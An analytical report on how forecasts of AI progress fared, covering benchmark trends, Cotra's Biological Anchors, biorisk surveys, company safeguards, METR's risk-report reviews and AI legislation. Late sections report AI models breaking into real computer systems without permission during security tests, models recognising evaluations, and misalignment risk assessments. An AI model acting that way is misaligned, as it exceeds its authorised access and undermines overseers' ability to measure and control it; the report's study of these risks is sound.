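Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted each curve to early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another observation and repeated this. On three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

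The fourth measure, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, so a change would have been hard to detect. The other three measures focus mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

It is less certain how much of the acceleration came from the new methods. Companies also began using more computing power for each answer at about the same time. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its combined index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

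Failing to foresee reasoning models would also have made forecasts only a little too low. Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through their combined scores up to September 2024, deliberately choosing the worst possible moment for such a forecast, and the line only slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Forecasters whose predictions for that period were far too low must have made other mistakes as well.

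It is also hard to show that forecasters ignored new methods rather than doubting they would work. In 2022, for example, Steinhardt listed possible improvements for MATH and expected only some of them to happen, but most did.

### Starting from old numbers

Companies test models privately before releasing them, so the public record is always somewhat behind. Forecasters may not have the latest public number either. AI Digest's survey originally gave 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, and the organisers updated the figure several weeks later, after o3 had scored 71.7%. Epoch AI found that some people who made lower forecasts had reasoned from the 55% figure. The expert panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon had a similar problem, because the record doubled while the survey was open.

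A forecaster who has the growth rate right but starts from a number that is four months old will be four months late. If the quantity doubles every four months, the forecast will be half the true value. But an old starting point can't by itself make a forecast three years late, as the one for MATH was, or nearly three decades late, as the one for famous mathematical problems was. It also doesn't guarantee a low forecast, since the combined forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

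Secrecy matters more for questions about what happens inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main public source on how much AI is speeding up one company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Seeing that evidence might not have settled much, though, because METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

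### Judging tasks by human difficulty

AI learned to write a good high school history essay before robots could fold laundry as well as a shop employee. In 2016, AI researchers had expected the reverse. Most adults can fold a shirt, while writing a good essay takes years of schooling, so anyone who ranked the two tasks by how hard they are for people would have put them in the wrong order.

That is only an interpretation, because the respondents weren't asked for their reasons. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey did mention the difficulty of the Cybench hacking tasks. But only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI couldn't tell how their sense that the tasks were hard had led them to a specific number.

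In some areas, how hard a task is for people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's time horizon depends on this, and Ho and colleagues could predict a model's time horizon fairly well from its benchmark results, explaining 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Human working time seems useful for comparing one programming task with another but misleading for comparing writing an essay with folding laundry. Relying on human difficulty would therefore make forecasts too early for robots and too late for language, which is roughly the pattern in the surveys.

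### Betting on little change

Superforecasters mostly earned their reputations on questions about wars, elections and treaties. Most of the dramatic events in such questions don't happen before the deadline, so a forecaster who leans towards "no" will do well. The same habit would make forecasts too low on AI benchmarks, where the record can change several times a year. That might explain why superforecasters expected less of AI than domain experts did in the 2022 tournament.

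However, the same superforecasters overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture, where a general habit of betting on little change would have made their forecasts more accurate. A simpler explanation is that they knew less about AI.

In 2026, superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected faster progress on time horizons than the experts did. If a habit kept superforecasters' forecasts low in 2022, it was no longer doing so for this measure.

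### Protecting a reputation

In March 2025, Todd argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers, Todd recalls, saw the article as buying into AI company leaders' hype, but Todd now thinks it underestimated the pace of progress. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, writes that the people with the best records of forecasting AI capabilities succeeded by "taking log-linear graphs seriously even if they sound sci-fi". Steady doubling appears as a straight line on such a graph, and extending the line soon leads to absurd-sounding claims.

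Fear of ridicule could lower forecasts considerably. Suppose an overestimate hurts a forecaster three times as much as an underestimate of the same size. The forecaster's best choice is then to announce their 25th percentile instead of their median. Somebody with Cotra's beliefs about time horizons in 2026 would announce about 16 hours instead of 24.

Nobody has shown that people forecast lower in public than they privately believe. Hypermind paid forecasters for accuracy, and their forecasts for MATH and MMLU were still far too low. Company leaders have an incentive to forecast high, because bold predictions attract investors and staff. A direct test would be to collect public and anonymous forecasts from the same people and compare them.

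### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020 was the most influential attempt of its time to forecast transformative AI from first principles. Its median date was around 2050. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can say exactly how wrong that date was, but several of the numbers behind it can now be checked. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that the method was sound and that one poor estimate caused most of the error.

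The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. Cotra averaged several guesses, giving more weight to the plausible ones. Some were based on the computing power of the human brain. The most extreme, 10^45 operations, was based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history.
2. Estimate how fast effective computing grows. This is the amount of computing used in training, multiplied by improvements in how efficiently software uses it.
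3. Work out when the second number catches up with the first.

The biological comparisons, which critics attacked most, turned out to matter little. The highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the answer. Cotra also came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper.

Cotra's report forecast too low because it underestimated growth in effective computing. The report and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it both implied that effective computing would grow about 3.6 times a year, but a later check by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, put the real figure at 10.7. Most of the gap came from software efficiency, which Cotra had assumed would improve by 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

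Astral Codex Ten gives a rough estimate of the increase required: about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Corrected for computing only | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Corrected for software only | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Corrected for both | 10.7 times | 12 |

These figures leave out most of the detail in the real models, so they don't reproduce the published dates. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to about 2030.

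Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on the software estimate than on any other main part of the model. It relied mainly on one paper, which found that researchers in 2019 needed 44 times less computing to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. She then lowered the rate, because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like this one but not on general intelligence.

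On a logarithmic scale, that cautious adjustment accounts for about a third of the error in the software estimate. The rest came from the choice of test, which was matching AlexNet, an easy task by 2019. Later research found that efficiency improves up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

The corrected figure of threefold is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues estimate that software improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability about sixfold each year, but their estimates for different families of models range from no improvement to fiftyfold. A forecaster who treats threefold as a fact would repeat part of the original mistake.

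The report also expressed too little uncertainty, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the model used fixed values for important quantities such as software progress. If Cotra had entered a wide range instead, the model would have given early dates more probability, and the calculation might have shown how much depended on that one input. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed early on that the software estimate had very little support, though his main objection concerned the price of computing.

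Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole approach, partly because he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, that hasn't happened, since today's systems are still improving along the lines Cotra described. But Yudkowsky was right that there was more than one way for AI to arrive before 2050.

### Remedies that forecasters have tested

Extending a trend is the best-tested remedy. Neither individual forecasters nor their combined forecasts beat it in the 2022 tournament, though few of the questions were about AI. Epoch AI's test of eight curves, which covered only AI, supports using trends but doesn't settle which curve to use. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the best one but imply very different futures.

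Combining forecasts can also hide people who were right. The expert panel's median forecast for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro was 33% by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute hopes to find out which panelists are consistently accurate and what else they believe. That could help if it has enough independent questions to separate skill from luck.

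Ho and colleagues combined benchmarks into a common scale partly because single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. They also tested whether the scale could give early warning of an acceleration. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time when the pace hadn't changed. On real data, they found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just short of their twofold threshold for an alarm.

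Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, which makes good forecasts much cheaper. But they may still make the same errors as people when the question is about AI itself. Claude, for example, gave a 0.05% chance to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shortly before one appeared.

Other proposals remain untested. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to challenge the assumptions of influential forecasting models, as happens with climate models, and to compare the models' predictions with events as they happen. If someone had done this for Biological Anchors in 2021, the software estimate would have been an obvious assumption to challenge. Todd's remedy was to think in odds and put more weight on the recent trend. He believes his forecasts became more accurate once he did, but he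 is judging his own work over less than a year.

### When trend lines fail

A straight line on a logarithmic graph assumes that the growth rate won't change, but the rate will rise if AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project had built this possibility into its model, but Lifland and colleagues still called the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic "very unexpected". Assuming that growth will keep accelerating is also risky, because an accelerating curve fitted to a few years of data can soon predict almost anything.

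Trend lines also fail when the test becomes too easy. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. METR's original tasks had become too easy by early 2026, and timing two skilled people on each of fifty 32-hour replacements would take 3,200 hours of work. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November, public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. That is close to Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours and far below the 100 hours she guessed in March, although the change of tasks makes both comparisons uncertain.

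A trend can also hold on a benchmark but mislead people about how well AI does other work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than METR's and often have no clear test of success, so the comparison doesn't prove METR's measurements wrong. But a forecaster could predict the benchmark perfectly and still greatly overestimate how much work AI can do unaided inside a company.

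## What did late forecasts cost safety preparation?

Experts' predictions of when AI would match leading virologists on a laboratory test were too late by about five years or more. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had both added stronger biological safeguards within about three months of that result. There is little public evidence that forecasting errors have delayed safeguards by a similar amount of time. The harm to measurement is easier to see, because AI saturated the best tests of some dangerous abilities before researchers had harder ones ready.

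*The AI Risk Spectrum* expresses a common view, that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, "leaving safety measures consistently behind the curve". But safeguards can be late for many reasons. A late forecast had a cost only if three things are true:

- somebody relied on it when deciding what to do
- a better forecast would have changed the decision
- the change would have mattered

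A wrong forecast harms a company's safety preparation only if the company looked at it, a better forecast would have changed the company's decision, and the resulting safeguard would have worked. The second condition is usually the hardest to show because it depends on something that didn't happen. The best evidence would be a dated plan that gives the forecast as a reason, but organisations seldom publish those.

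### A safeguard that takes 18 months

How much a late forecast can harm safety preparation depends on how long a safeguard takes to put in place. Suppose a company needs 18 months to build a safeguard and expects the dangerous capability in 48 months, so it plans to start in month 30. If the capability arrives in month 24, the company won't have started, and if it keeps to its plan, the safeguard will be 24 months late.

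| Plan | Capability arrives in month 24 | Capability arrives in month 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish by month 48 | 24 months late | On time |
| Finish by month 24 | On time | 24 months early |
| Start when the capability arrives | 18 months late | 18 months late |

If the capability comes early, a company with no forecast does better than one that sticks to a bad forecast. As long as a company notices the capability at once and starts work, the gap between the capability's arrival and a finished safeguard can't be longer than the time needed to build the safeguard. A forecast can therefore be five years wrong and leave a gap of only a few months, if the safeguard is nearly finished.

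Planning for month 24 closes the gap but may mean building the safeguard two years too soon. The company then pays for a safeguard it doesn't need yet, and it may have guessed wrong about the models the safeguard has to work on. If it gives the early date a 10% chance and the late date 90%, planning for the early date is worthwhile when a month without protection is more than nine times as bad as a month of having the safeguard too soon. For a biological weapon, a month without protection might be far worse than that, so a company could accept 48 months as its median forecast and still be right to plan for 24.

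### Virologists and o3

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants then estimated the risk again assuming AI had reached each of 13 capabilities, and predicted when AI would reach each one.

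One of these capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match that team. Most participants didn't expect AI to do so until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%.

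The experts' other answers allow a rough estimate of the harm a delay might do. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from tricking models into ignoring their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If these estimates are right, each year without both measures adds 0.85 percentage points of risk, or at least 850 expected deaths. But the estimates are forecasts too, and they apply only if AI gives amateurs far more help than anyone has yet measured.

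Anthropic switched on stricter protections against biological misuse on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as "high" risk in biology, and applied the safeguards required at that level. Both companies acted because they couldn't rule out that their models could help a novice make a weapon, though neither had firm evidence of this.

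People could therefore use o3 for about three months before OpenAI applied its stronger safeguards to a model. That delay may have done harm, but the survey probably didn't cause it, because Williams and colleagues published their results in July 2025, after Anthropic had acted. The companies may have consulted biologists with similar views, but if so, the companies still acted years before most of the survey's experts expected AI to be this capable.

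In the other well-known forecast on this subject, AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological risk level to "high" in 2025. Epoch AI suggests this was too low partly because some respondents expected OpenAI to play down the risk.

This forecast was too low, but it is hard to find a decision that it made worse, because a 30% chance within a year was already a strong reason to prepare. Under the assumptions of the lead-time example, preparing for an early date that has a 30% chance is worthwhile if a month without protection is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a month of having the safeguard too soon.

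### The trial in which AI didn't help

Forecasters underestimated AI's score on the virology test but overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models available in summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers often use to carry genes.

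Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

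About five people succeeded in the first group and about four in the second. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. The 95% interval for the group with AI runs from roughly 1% to 13%, so AI might have nearly doubled the success rate. But the interval excludes the 27% the median forecaster expected.

Virologists made the largest errors, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. After learning the results, forecasters slightly lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most still expected AI to become more helpful, but slowly. The median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

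Both errors can be real, because giving the right advice about a failed experiment is different from enabling a beginner to carry out the experiment. Even in written tests, whether AI outperforms experts depends on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, compared with 54% for experts.

The trial also suggests that the safeguards of May and July 2025 may have come before AI could give most novices much useful help. Early protection is a benefit, but *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a public reply in which Dario Amodei lists biological safeguards among the measures that have been very costly to Anthropic commercially. Amodei says the company made them so strong because of worrying results in trials of biological uplift, and that it has since blocked potential attempts to use its models for weapons. If so,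 the early work was worthwhile, but Amodei has an interest in presenting it that way.

### Tests that ran out

By early 2026, METR's time-horizon tasks could barely distinguish between the best models. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached 12 hours around April 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about that level in February 2026, fourteen months sooner.

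Anyone who used the older trend to decide when to build harder tasks would have started much too late. It is unclear whether METR used it this way. In March, Cotra, who works there, doubted that colleagues could create new software tasks that would stay hard enough for AI through the year. METR had such tasks by November. Timing skilled people on tasks this long takes thousands of hours, so an accurate forecast would have helped only if METR had also had the staff to act on it.

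The time horizon may also stop being a useful measure of difficulty for long tasks. Cotra points out that people can usually split a month of programming into smaller pieces, so a model that can do each piece might be able to do the whole. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed using the time a large team would need instead.

In the meantime, METR relied on less standardised evidence. Its June 2026 progress report drew on eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight (METR, 2026). It also used public information about what AI had done in the real world, and notable cases where evidence of a capability was missing. On MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI and METR, models had to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and could complete tasks that would take people weeks. This evidence is enough to show that models are very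 capable, but less useful for showing that they are still below a particular limit.

AI companies had the same difficulty. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a small survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests.

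In its next report, in August, Anthropic still called this risk low, but with less confidence because models had saturated its best task-based tests, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR later examined the company's private data and agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

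METR reached a similar conclusion about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged in October that the risk of catastrophic harm as of July was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

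A safety argument that relies on a model's limited abilities weakens as models improve, so how long it holds depends on the pace of progress. Suppose such an argument holds until time horizons have doubled twice. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would last 14 months. At the 3.6-month rate that METR reported in November, it would last just over seven. A company that expected the older rate might not look for a better argument until months after the first one had failed.

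So far, the shortage of tests has made people less sure how safe the models are, but it is not known to have caused a catastrophe or allowed a clearly dangerous release. METR agreed each time that the risk was low. The consequences could become much worse if a model crosses a dangerous threshold and nobody can tell.

### What researchers chose to work on

Forecasts could also affect what research people choose. Somebody who expects decades of warning can start a ten-year project, but somebody who expects three years needs quick results. A field that expected AGI around 2050 might therefore have put too much into slow projects and too little into urgent ones. This is plausible, but public evidence is scarce because funders rarely say what they would have supported if they had expected AGI sooner.

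Late forecasts do not seem to have stopped one major funder from prioritising AI risk, however. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and gave this as a reason to prioritise the risks of AI. A funder that acts on a 10% chance doesn't have to wait until its median date is near. Cotra's later report, which had a median of around 2050, could still have affected how the organisation divided its money between fast and slow projects, but the date alone doesn't show that it did.

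Under Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, a two-year safety project starting in January 2027 had about a 50% chance of finishing before such AI arrived. Under the forecast he and his colleagues made that November, the same project would probably finish too late.

Lifland and colleagues responded by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, or at least a substantial slowdown. They argue that companies aren't on track to make such a system share their aims, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. But they had been warning about fast progress since 2025, so the new forecast changed their urgency more than their priorities.

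Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report how their models do on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to pass them. Outside experts can't properly audit a company's safety until there are agreed standards.

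More researchers might have worked on these methods if they had expected to need them by 2026. But the subject is also difficult, and companies have commercial reasons to keep evidence private. Cotra reports that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety. They did so after their models had misbehaved, which suggests that incidents rather than forecasts changed their decisions.

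### Delays with other causes

Late forecasts don't seem to have been the main reason for poor preparation, because even companies that said they expected AGI soon were poorly prepared. The Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies in summer 2025 on how well they were preparing for extreme risks, and none got more than a D. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, companies were claiming at the time that they would build AGI within the decade.

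Competition explains some decisions better than late forecasts do. Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance that its models were safe. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, faulted it for this. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, and argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if its models are among the best. On that view, it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down on its own even if it had a perfect forecast.

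Other failures were operational. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. That is several times as long as the delay before OpenAI applied its stronger safeguards in 2025, although a gap in one filter isn't the same as having no protection. Forecasting wouldn't have helped, because the filter already existed.

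The same is true of three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, in which its models got into real computer systems without permission during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier publications but hadn't fixed them.

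Hacking ability is closer to a true surprise. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" the ability to hack at the level of a nation state in its Mythos model. Anthropic delayed the model's release, and in April it announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to prevent a security crisis. An accurate forecast might have allowed that work to start months earlier. But Anthropic controlled access to the model, so it could gain some of the time it needed by delaying the release.

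Some preparations came too soon. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework included persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk. AI Digest's respondents gave a 40% chance that the persuasion risk level would reach "high" in 2025, but OpenAI removed the category that April. These precautions took fairly little effort, but an organisation that prepared for every early forecast would have less time for the dangers that did arrive.

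### Commitments that wait for a measurement

An AI company can rely less on forecasts by tying its safeguards to what its models can do. It promises to add particular protections when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and tests each new model against that threshold. The company then doesn't need to know whether a model will reach it in 2026 or 2030. OpenAI's "high" level for biological risk works this way, as do many of the commitments in Anthropic's safety policy.

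The safeguard still takes time to build, so the company needs a warning before the dangerous capability arrives. Suppose again that building it takes 18 months, and that the company starts when a model reaches an earlier warning level. If progress from the warning level to the dangerous one takes 12 months, the safeguard will be six months late. If the company also takes six months to notice that a model has reached the warning level, the safeguard will be 12 months late. In general, the delay is the build time plus the time taken to notice, minus the time between the two levels.

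The company therefore still has to forecast the speed of progress to decide how early the warning should come, even though a threshold protects it against being wrong about the date. If progress is twice as fast as it expected, the 12 months between warning and danger shrink to six, and in the same example the safeguard will be 18 months late.

The main weakness of this approach is that measurement is slow. For example, METR said in November, nearly four months after the date its review covered, that Anthropic's July models may have crossed the early warning threshold. If METR is right, Anthropic didn't recognise that its models had crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists other limitations, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Either could make a test result misleading.

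Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report describes changes to two of them since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision may fix a badly written threshold or postpone an expensive requirement, and outsiders need to see the company's reasons to tell which.

A company can shorten the delay by practising its safety duties before they apply. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might act against people's interests, to practise for duties that would begin only when a future model passed a threshold. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and later recommended that Anthropic also publish indicators that would show progress sooner than its staff survey could.

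Another remedy is to apply safeguards whenever tests can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for biology in 2025. Weak tests then become a reason for caution rather than delay. But if models have saturated the tests, a company may never be able to rule this out, and the safeguards would then be permanent. A company can accept a permanent filter on questions about viruses, but it would find it much harder to keep a promise to stop training new models.

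## What did late forecasts cost public policy?

Laws seldom contain forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so it is hard to show that an underestimate delayed one. The best-documented case is encryption. US officials planned its replacement around the arrival of quantum computers, but AI found weaknesses before those computers arrived. Lobbying, international competition and slow procedure did more than forecasts to delay AI laws in the European Union and California. As with safeguards, a late forecast did harm only if a better one would have led officials to a better decision.

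### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. It had no category for general-purpose models, which one company trains and others adapt to many uses. The Commission came closest in a line of the preamble, where it asked suppliers of "pre-trained models" to cooperate with the companies that built products on them.

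OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so officials didn't need a forecast to know that general-purpose models existed. But they assumed that a system's maker would choose its purpose in advance, which became less true as models improved. Even an accurate forecast might not have changed the draft, because EU product-safety law usually regulates products according to their intended purpose. The Commission wanted its definition of AI to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", but that aim can't be scored as a prediction.

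Governments had started to bring general-purpose models into the Act before ChatGPT's release, though ChatGPT often gets the credit. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, drafted an article that mostly left such systems outside the law. France, the next chair, drafted duties for them in May 2022. The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for ChatGPT to have been the cause. The later changes are easier to attribute to it. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 gave the makers of large models separate duties, and the final law, agreed that December, is stricter for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

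In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American ones. The governments resisted the rules because of lobbying and international rivalry, and because they expected the models to be valuable rather than weak.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, 52 months after the proposal, and the Commission could enforce them with fines only from August 2026. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months for most of that period, a rate that would multiply it about 170-fold over the full 52 months. To write detailed rules in 2021 that fitted the models of 2025, a legislature would have needed either a very good forecast or a way to revise the rules later.

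The EU has since postponed some of the other duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* give the new dates.

| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
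| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The official reasons for the postponement have little to do with forecasts. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one aim was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines they needed before the high-risk rules began. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* describes the delay as part of a wider plan to simplify digital rules. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause.

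The amendments loosened the law, but they also banned more uses of AI and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and they took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The original Act had taken 40 months. Much of the delay in EU law therefore seems to depend on how urgent politicians think a change is, which either a forecast or a letter from forty chief executives could affect.

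### California's veto and second attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to a catastrophe.

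Many supporters expected the danger to come soon. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

Some of the bill's opponents expected AI to progress slowly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had written that May that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. But most of the arguments against the bill would have applied however fast AI improved. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of state ones and warned that engineers would leave California. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers.

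Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His veto message called AI a "fast-moving technology" and agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill looked only at a model's size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities, which he thought the bill lacked. He did not justify the veto by predicting slow progress.

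His own prediction about small models has been half right. If software improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, as the check on Cotra's 2020 model suggests, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 could be matched two years later with about a ninth as many. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of models that are as capable as those it was written to cover. But the abilities that have most alarmed governments in 2026, hacking and cryptography, first appeared in the largest companies' newest models, which the bill would very probably have covered.

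After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including Li, to study the subject. In their final report, in June 2025, they found that the evidence of risks from weapons and from loss of control had grown since their draft in March. On September 29, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It has no audit or shutdown requirement and no special liability for catastrophes.

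SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about a year later than most of SB 1047 would have. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report about six weeks later. Had SB 53 been in force, it would have required both reports by the day of release. Nobody has shown that these late reports hurt anyone, and underestimating AI was only one of several causes of the law's delay, probably a minor one. The audits might have mattered more, but California still hasn't required them.

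### Encryption and the wrong threat

Public-key encryption lets strangers, such as a shopper and an online shop, set up a private connection. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could reverse the ones most commonly used. Nobody has built a computer that large, but governments have spent years preparing replacements, called post-quantum cryptography.

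A White House memorandum of May 2022 aimed to remove as much of the risk from quantum computers as feasible by 2035. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed on June 22, set earlier dates for the government's most important systems outside national security. Agencies must replace these systems' methods for setting up secret keys by the end of 2030, and their methods for producing digital signatures, which prove where a message or program came from, by the end of 2031. The order names quantum computers as the threat and doesn't mention AI.

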